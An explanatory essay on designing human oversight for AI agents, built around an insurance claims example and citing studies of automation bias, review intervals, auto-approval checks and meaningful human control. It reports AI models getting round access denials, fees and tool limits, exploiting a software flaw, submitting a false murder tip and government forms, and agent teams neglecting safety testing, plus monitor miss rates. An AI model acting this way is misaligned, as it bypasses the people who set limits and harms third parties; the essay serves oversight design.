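A confidence threshold would not have helped, because the model could have been quite sure, and correct, that it would complete the form. The ban on anything "destructive" might have covered a false witness statement, but only if the model interpreted the word that way. Banning all forms would have been too broad, since a search box is also a form. More generally, a list of forbidden acts permits anything its writers forgot to include.

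The alternative is to list what the agent may do and have it ask about the rest. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies this old principle of computer security to business agents, so that an action goes ahead only if every relevant control explicitly allows it. The claims agent might have permission to submit forms on the contractors' booking site and nowhere else. At first it would ask about many harmless actions. The coverage manager could answer each question and add the action to the list, as she does with rulings on the meaning of "sudden". She should classify the actions, because an agent trying to finish a task is a poor judge of whether its own next step needs approval.

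Even a list of permitted acts can let harmful ones through if its entries are too broad. Software that checks only the type of action can't distinguish an invented murder tip from a search for opening hours, because both are form submissions. The insurer therefore has to name particular sites and forms, and accept that the agent will be less useful on the rest of the web.

Some designers would rather have the agent apply the rules in its own reasoning. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), Bandara, Gore and colleagues propose that the agent consult its rules before every consequential action, then proceed, correct itself or escalate. Each action must satisfy four layers of rules. For the insurer, a global rule might forbid showing one customer's file to another. A workflow rule might require a photograph with every water claim, and a rule for this agent might cap its payments at £1,000. After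 a regional flood, a situational rule might send every refusal in the area to the coverage manager.

An agent that reasons about rules can detect things that simple software can't, such as a promise of money in the middle of a friendly email. Bandara and colleagues argue that this reasoning also makes compliance more robust than external enforcement. But they acknowledge that the same check can give different answers on different runs, and that hostile text can cause a model to ignore its rules. If a check works 99 times in 100 and the agent faces 500 irreversible actions a year, about five will go through without approval. So the insurer should have ordinary software block the action wherever it can recognise it, and rely on the agent's judgement only for what no other control can detect.

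After the murder tip, Anthropic imposed an outside control by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Official guidance for agents also uses approval points. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, announced by the country's digital ministry in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), advises businesses that deploy agents to limit the agents' autonomy and access, and to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". These checkpoints resemble the approval list in Liang and colleagues' protocol, and somebody must likewise decide which actions to include. For an insurer, scrapping the cabinet is probably significant and pricing a floor probably isn't, but people could reasonably disagree about a refusal letter.

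The framework is voluntary, as the legal publisher Conventus Law explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An insurer that leaves refusal letters off its list therefore breaks no rule, but may be held legally accountable for them. When the framework launched, it was open to public comment and case studies of good practice, so its advice on checkpoints may become more specific.

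### When the way is blocked

The murder tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Fortune reports that, in a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

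Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year. The report describes individual cases and doesn't give the number of times models met an obstacle and stopped, so it can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. It does suggest that meeting an obstacle should be a separate trigger for asking a person.

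Suppose the claims agent suspects that the kitchen leak began in the flat upstairs. It asks the insurer's records system for the neighbour's claim file, and the system denies access. The agent may be 99% sure that the file would settle the matter, and it may know another way to get it, but neither gives it permission to read the file. If anything, confidence makes matters worse, because an agent that is sure the file holds the answer has more reason to look for a way around the refusal.

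Stopping at every obstacle would make the agent useless, since websites go down and plumbers change their email addresses. The insurer has to distinguish a fault from a refusal. A page that fails to load is usually a fault, so the agent can try again. A login screen, a fee, a usage limit or a message denying access usually means that someone has decided to keep people out or set conditions for entry. The agent should then report what it was trying to do, why, and what stopped it. An adjuster may have the authority to open the file or pay the fee, in which case the delay is a few minutes.

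A records system may deny access because an administrator forgot to add the agent to a list. The agent can't tell this from a deliberate refusal, so it should ask a person then too. As a working rule, the agent may repeat a request by the same route a few times and may use alternatives that the insurer approved beforehand, such as telephoning a plumber whose email bounces. It needs a person's approval for any other route to the same thing.

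Anthropic is also changing its training to make models less likely to press on in this way. But an insurer can't tell from outside whether the training worked for the next obstacle its agent will meet, so it should still protect the neighbour's file with a control that holds even if the agent tries to get round it.

### Small acts that add up

A cap of £1,000 per payment doesn't limit the agent's total spending. Builders often bill in stages, so a £6,300 kitchen may be billed as seven invoices of £900 for stripping out, drying, plumbing and so on. The agent could pay every one without asking, even if it isn't trying to avoid the cap. An agent that settles 40 claims an hour at £900 each spends £36,000 an hour within its limit.

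Tallam argues that the characteristic risk of agents is that each action may be permitted while the sequence changes a business process in a way that nobody authorised. The usual access-control software checks each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it can't detect the pattern.

For money, the insurer can easily fix this by adding a cap per claim and another per day. If a routine £300 claim brings the agent to its daily limit, an adjuster who examines only that claim will find nothing wrong. She needs to look at the whole day's payments, and perhaps ask why there were twice as many as on Monday.

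Under Tallam's design, an agent that hands work to a second agent can pass on only part of its own authority, so a claims agent that can't read medical records can't get them by asking a helper. Helpers should also draw on one shared budget, since five helpers with a £1,000 cap each could spend £5,000 between them.

Other combinations of actions can cause harm that a numerical limit wouldn't catch. The claims agent is allowed to read a homeowner's medical notes, because she has asked for temporary housing on health grounds, and it is also allowed to write to contractors. If it reads the notes and then writes to a contractor, it might mention her asthma in a message about mould. Tallam proposes making permission depend on what the agent has already done, so that an agent that has read confidential material can't send messages outside the company for the rest of the session.

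Applied without exception, that rule would stop the agent from booking a plumber for anyone with a medical note on file. Tallam therefore includes responses between allowing and forbidding. The system can pause the agent, remove some of its permissions, change the action, postpone it, reverse it or call in a person. In this case, it might remove everything but the address and appointment time from the message and then send it, without taking up an adjuster's time.

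Tallam's test version of the decision software takes a few millionths of a second per decision, which is fast enough to check every action. The full system has not yet been tested with working agents. Someone also has to anticipate the dangerous combinations of actions, and some will look harmless. When Baum and colleagues' imaginary assistant declined a series of meetings, mostly with students, no total went over a limit and no confidential file was involved. To find a pattern like that, a person has to review the agent's work periodically, even when nothing has triggered a check.

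### How far between checks

If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of getting ten steps in a row right, but only a 37% chance of getting 100 right. A rule that requires a person's review only when a single step's chance of being right falls below 95% would let this agent run indefinitely, because each step stays at 99%.

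The 37% is only a rough guide. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, for example when a contractor's invoice contradicts the price they worked out earlier. Errors may also cluster. If every step in one batch of 100 is wrong and the next 99 batches are perfect, the agent is right on 99% of steps, but 99% of its batches contain no error. But one early misreading can spoil work that was otherwise correct, as when the agent mistakes a shadow for damp and then prices the wrong repair.

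Liang and colleagues' step budget catches an agent that can't finish a task, but not one that repeats a mistake in tasks it finishes quickly. An agent that settles 300 claims in a dozen steps each would never exceed a budget of 40 steps per claim, even if it had misread "sudden" since the first claim. To catch that error, the insurer needs a counter that keeps running across claims and resets only when a person has looked at the work.

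How high should the counter go? Let c be the cost of a review, e the chance of an error at each step and w the cost of redoing one step. If a person reviews the work every n steps, the review adds c/n to the cost of each step. An error spoils the work from the point where it occurs until the next review. On average that is half the interval, or n/2 steps, which cost w·n/2 to redo. Since each step has a chance e of starting such an error, the cost per step is

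c/n + e·w·n/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2c/(e·w))

Computer engineers use a formula of the same form to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs £10, the error rate is 1% per step and rework costs £0.20 per step. Then n is the square root of 20/0.002, or 100 steps.

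| Steps between reviews | Review, per step | Rework, per step | Total, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40p | 2.5p | 42.5p |
| 50 | 20p | 5p | 25p |
| 100 | 10p | 10p | 20p |
| 200 | 5p | 20p | 25p |
| 400 | 2.5p | 40p | 42.5p |

An insurer that gets the interval wrong by a factor of two pays only a quarter more, so rough estimates are good enough. The square root also dampens changes in the inputs, so if the agent's error rate falls to a quarter, the interval should only double.

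The formula slightly overstates the rework when intervals are long, because it counts two errors in the same stretch as two separate repairs. If redoing everything from the first error fixes both, and the repeated work is free of new errors, an exact calculation gives a best interval of about 170 steps. But reviewing every 170 steps instead of every 100 saves only about a penny a step, and the shorter interval leaves a margin in case the agent is less reliable than its record suggests.

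A more serious assumption is that the reviewer finds every error. Suppose she has a 50% chance of spotting each remaining error at each review. Errors then survive for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval between reviews falls from 100 steps to 58. The insurer would pay for nearly twice as many reviews because each one is less effective, and it might do better to give her more time for each.

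The formula also applies only if the insurer can undo whatever a reviewer finds. The insurer might be able to undo notes, prices and draft letters at 20p a step, but it can't bring back a scrapped cabinet, however frequent the reviews. It therefore needs a person to approve irreversible actions beforehand, as well as regular reviews of everything else.

It can combine them by letting the agent work freely but holding its payments and letters until the next review. Most of the work then stays reversible until a person has seen it. At 40 claims an hour and a dozen steps per claim, the agent reaches 100 steps about every twelve and a half minutes. During office hours, the homeowner would therefore wait perhaps a quarter of an hour longer for her money. If her claim comes up after the adjuster has gone home, she waits until morning.

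## Do human reviewers catch the errors passed to them?

An adjuster who reviews the agent's work every 100 steps, or who must approve the scrapping of a cabinet, protects the homeowner only if she notices what is wrong. Automation bias, her readiness to accept the agent's answer, can make her miss errors even on her first claim, while approval fatigue develops only after many requests. A shorter queue should reduce fatigue, but it won't help an adjuster who believes the agent reads photographs better than she does.

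### The operator's half-hour

Engineers faced both problems long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants where computers had taken over much of the control and operators were left to watch for faults. She cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

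Bainbridge's other argument applies even to an alert operator. A plant installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is working properly. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator should reject one. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Skills also fade without practice, and she reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand. An insurance adjuster who has approved payments for three years without visiting a kitchen may have the same problem, though she can still visit and measure the moisture in the wood herself.

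Green (2021) made a similar case about public policy in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidance, that cover human oversight of algorithms such as those that advise judges on pretrial release. The vast majority of the research suggested that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Green concluded that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto the officials who use the algorithms. Green proposed that an agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm.

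### Doctors, recruiters and social workers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

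The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the whole drop in accuracy came from the three altered cases, the doctors with flawed advice got about 62% of those right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used the advice, though nobody had to.

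This comparison probably overstates automation bias, because the control group had good advice. Some of the gap reflects the benefit of that advice, and only a third group with no advice could have separated this benefit from the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with the same limitation, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But wrong advice does seem to do harm of its own, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

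Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human reviewers stop AI systems from discriminating. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a generic system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the work for the European Commission, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. In this setting, changing the system did more to reduce discrimination than having a person check it. One likely reason is that reviewers can rarely see discrimination in a single file.

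A trial in child protection had a much better result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe the trial, which took place at an American agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families (N = 4,681 for the whole trial), the team could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

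The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to things it didn't measure, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills think it may have been crucial that the workers had information the algorithm lacked and that they discussed each case as a group. The trial shows that the algorithm helped the workers, but it doesn't directly show that they caught its errors. To examine that, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what the algorithm would have done alone, because letting it decide was legally and practically impossible. By their estimates, the workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have alone.

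### One dangerous command

The most direct test of step-by-step approval comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced those requests on most of its plans with an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's evidence.

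A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. None of these commands ran. The testers refused 143 of them (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check caught 800 that the testers missed, and missed six that they caught.

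| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Having a tester review the commands the check allowed would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but they don't suggest that people were good at noticing what the check missed.

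Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on. Some testers may not have understood the commands. Others may have reasoned that they had nothing to lose in a test environment. This is the study's most serious weakness, because developers might look harder when their own database is at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

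In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people use their judgement more readily on a plan than on a single command. We can't conclude much from the 97% alone, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

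Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The announcement gives no flagging rates, so auto mode could still have the higher rate of such harm across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm, it would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Users who kept manual approval may also have been doing riskier work.

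In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the check is better than constant approval. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still passed it. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, and would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

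A survey from outside the company does support the finding that people approve actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among other developers. Knowing about the risks didn't help either, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness. Together with the doctors' 20 hours of training, this suggests that warning adjusters about automation bias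 won't help an insurer much.

### How the check decides what a person sees

Many actions never reach the automated check. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the agent can read and search files without it. The agent can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the check, a second model that sees what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do. It doesn't see the agent's explanation, so a persuasive justification can't influence it.

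This second model starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. It reasons at length about the danger and what the user authorised only if that decision is to block. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning stage cut this to 0.4%. But the reasoning stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate after reasoning could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

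In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. People also find it hard to judge how far an instruction extends, as they do with the terms of an insurance policy. Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

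A block usually goes to the agent first, along with the reason. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar check in Cursor, a competing coding tool. It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They say earlier controls blocked roughly 40% of actions at some business customers. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures because it counts chats, not actions. A chat usually contains many actions, so the share of actions that interrupt the user is probably well below 7%. A low interruption rate isn't evidence of safety, though, because a check that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone. Gomes and McPeak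 say they also tested Cursor's check on dangerous cases, but they don't report how often it missed them.

### What the person still decides

In principle, a good filter should make the reviewer's job easier. Suppose that ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that the filter catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. A person who reads everything would see one dangerous action in every thousand, and Bainbridge considered that kind of watching humanly impossible. The filter would block about 49 actions, nine of them dangerous. A person reviewing only those 49 should refuse nearly one in five.

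Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar arrangement, and the filter didn't help. 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group had to decide on every action. A second group saw only the ten that a model had escalated. The model escalated all seven oversteps, but people in the second group blocked only 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on every action.

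A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about, a higher share than either of the other groups.

The 46% isn't an error rate, because some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, more than 80% of those asked in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had real money at stake, and 18 requests leave little time for fatigue to develop. The study does suggest that sending people fewer requests won't make them stricter if they approve for some other reason, such as the action sounding helpful.

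When a second model decides when to consult people, much of the human judgement is exercised beforehand, in choosing which systems the agent may trust, which actions the second model should block and what exceptions to allow. Anthropic lets users edit all of these settings but supplies defaults, including more than twenty rules for blocking. An insurer that kept a vendor's defaults would in effect be letting the vendor set its escalation threshold.

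An adjuster who sees only blocked claims may also lose her sense of what a normal claim looks like. The insurer needs a random sample of claims anyway to find errors nobody suspected, and reviewing it would help her keep that sense.

Some decisions shouldn't depend on the check. When the agent has no authority to decide, as with a generous reading of "sudden" after a flood, the insurer can send the question directly to the coverage manager, however safe it looks. Claude Code treats sending secrets or private code outside the company in a similar way. Anthropic designed the check never to approve such an action, so a person has to take responsibility for it.

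### Agents that leave the checking to others

A company short of reviewers might have its agents check one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, each agent or team built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each agent or team had to decide how much safety to give up.

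With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs that one agent built alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and five points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An insurer therefore can't test a team on one kind of claim and assume it will behave the same way on another.

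Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. The difference fell to four points when the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, based on a Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and the same explanation was weaker for the news task.

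Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements worked most reliably. This brought the sepsis teams back to a single agent's level on every model, but on the news task it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models were Anthropic's, and the work was done through the company's fellowship programme.

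For the kitchen claim, this suggests that an insurer with separate agents for photographs, the policy and payment should make a fourth responsible for the whole claim and let it stop the payment. The same problem could occur among people. An adjuster who knows that a claim has passed an automated check may assume that the check covered the photograph.

### Asking better questions

Many approval requests are hard to judge well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in current products consist of a raw command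 on one line. Previews of a plan or of the exact changes to a file give the user far more information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely.

An insurer could therefore replace a dozen small requests with one question about the whole claim: "Refuse $2,500 for the cabinet as old damage, and have it scrapped on Tuesday?" The adjuster can then see who will lose what, and when. But the adjuster can miss a small mistake in a larger question, so the photograph of the dark wood should appear next to the question.

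Reviewers also do better with information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial with doctors, in which 72 participants diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was deliberately wrong in three. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. We can't tell from the trial which of the two cues helped. The traffic light will be green when all the models share a mistake, so evidence from outside the models, such as a moisture reading or a call to the plumber, would be better.

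People can also contribute a different kind of check. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of laboratory agents caught only 12% to 26% of the errors made by one group of the agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. An adjuster might likewise leave the arithmetic to software and ask whether a hose that looked new could have dripped for months.

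None of this helps if the adjuster has no time to look or gets into trouble for refusing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, treats a person in the loop as weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, described skipping review under time pressure. If the claims agent settles forty claims an hour, the adjuster has 90 seconds for each if she must approve them all, but half an hour for each if she gets only two. Even then, an insurer that pays her by the number of claims she closes still rewards her for approving them.

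Reviewers with the authority to refuse a system's recommendations may still refuse the wrong ones. The hiring review cites a study of 15 companies in which managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees on average. So the insurer has to measure whether its adjusters improve on the agent's decisions, which is also the only way to get a realistic figure for reviewer accuracy to use in the threshold formula. It could plant 100 claims with known errors among the real ones over a year. If the adjusters caught 60, their true detection rate on such errors would probably be between 50% and 69%.

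Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. The insurer can reduce that risk by telling the adjusters that some claims are planted and identifying each one afterwards. It should also include some planted claims that are correct, because an adjuster who refused every claim would catch all 100 errors.

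## What makes human control over an AI system meaningful?

Suppose an adjuster approves every payment that the claims agent proposes. The adjuster is in the loop, and the insurer can truthfully tell a homeowner that a person approved the decision on the homeowner's kitchen. But the insurer would have made the same payments without the adjuster. Critics of this sort of approval ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase from a debate about weapons. It requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that someone be properly placed to answer for what the system does.

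### The weapons debate

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a campaign group. By 2014 it was a central theme of UN talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Liu and Xu find broad support for the idea in principle but no agreement on what it requires in practice. The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

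The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise judgment earlier than control. A commander who switches on a missile defence system for an hour, knowing what else is in the air, has judged that force is justified even if nobody checks the individual targets. Control, on a strict reading, would also require someone to be able to affect what happens during that hour. But "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and an engineer could not work out what to build from either word.

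The Geneva talks have not settled what makes human control meaningful. In 2023, member states asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). After the group adopted its final report in September 2026, Human Rights Watch called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

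The 128 member states decide by consensus, and their conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Most participating governments replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that the US asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Under the deal that negotiators reached, experts will work on an instrument until 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for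 binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

Liu and Xu see some value in the vagueness of "meaningful human control," because supporters and critics of autonomous weapons can both endorse the phrase. But an insurer that wants to know whether its adjuster has any control over an AI system needs a definition it can test.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers an account of what makes human control meaningful. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory, the two philosophers developed two conditions for a system that includes both people and machines.

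The first condition, tracking, is that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature but not humidity because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature and doesn't move when only the humidity changes.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have and why those effects matter morally. That person must also be in a position to answer for the system. A supervisor of a self-driving car who didn't know the traffic rules would fail this condition even if she watched the road closely.

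An insurer could test directly whether an AI agent's payments track a person's ruling. Suppose the coverage manager has ruled that "sudden" refers to the break in the pipe. The insurer has the agent decide 200 old claims twice, once under her ruling and once under the opposite one. Adjusters have already worked out that the payment should differ in 60 of the claims and stay the same in the other 140. If the agent changes the payment in 58 of those 60, its payments depend heavily on her ruling. If it changes only 20, it is mostly following something else, perhaps a definition from its training data.

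The adjuster who approves everything fails the same kind of test. Suppose the insurer gives her 100 claims with planted errors and she approves them all. There were good reasons to refuse each claim, but they made no difference to what the insurer paid. She needn't be unusually careless, given how often reviewers miss errors. She also does badly on tracing because, although her name is on each approval, she doesn't know how the agent tells damp from shadow and has no authority to change how it reads photographs.

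The coverage manager may never see the kitchen claim, but the payment would change if she changed her ruling, and she understands why the clause has two readings. On this definition, she has more control over the claim than the adjuster who approves it. Engineers' levels of human involvement, such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", would rank the adjuster higher.

It is harder to decide whose reasons should count. An agent that refuses borderline claims whenever the finance director wants to cut costs is tracking the director's reasons closely. Herman Veluwenkamp, in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), argues that a system should track considerations that actually count for or against an action, whether or not they move anyone. The director's agent would fail that test. But Veluwenkamp also sees a difficulty. If everyone has a reason to spare a family from living with rotting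 wood, an agent's response to that reason doesn't show who is responsible for the agent. Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The coverage manager has a particular duty to read the policy fairly because that is her job, so an agent that tracks this duty is tracking a reason that is hers in particular.

### Four properties to design for

Critics have complained that the concept of meaningful human control is ill-defined, leaves out the setting in which people use a system, and gives designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to address the lack of guidance by proposing four properties that a system should have.

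The first is an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which the system may operate. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which their automation is supposed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would have the domain cover what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For instance, an AI claims agent might be able to infer a drinking problem from the bottles in a kitchen photograph, but the insurer should prohibit that inference.

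The second property is that people and AI agents have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation. The paper's hiring scenario shows what can go wrong. A system is trained on videos of current employees and their performance reviews. It then scores recorded interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores. The employer may believe that a score measures conscientiousness when it partly measures resemblance to current employees.

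The third property is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. In the paper's other scenario, a driver must supervise an automated car at all times, though the manufacturer advertises how much it does by itself. When she needs to take over, the car shows a message and sounds an alarm, but it never checks whether she is paying attention. Holding her solely responsible for a crash two seconds after the alarm would be hard to justify. The adjuster with 90 seconds per claim is in much the same position.

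The fourth property is an explicit link between the AI agent's actions and those of people who know they are morally responsible. The insurer could record, for every refusal, which ruling the agent applied and who made it. The coverage manager would also have to know that the agent will apply her ruling to hundreds of homes.

These properties are easier to check than the original two conditions, but someone still has to decide what belongs in the moral domain and how much ability is enough. The planted claims would help with the second question, because they measure what the adjuster can catch in the time she has.

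### Near and distant reasons

A system can track some reasons perfectly and miss others. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons by how far they are from the action. Near reasons concern what to do now, such as braking for a pedestrian. Distant reasons are broader plans, values and commitments, such as wanting to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might brake, merge and give way correctly but still drive faster than its owner wanted.

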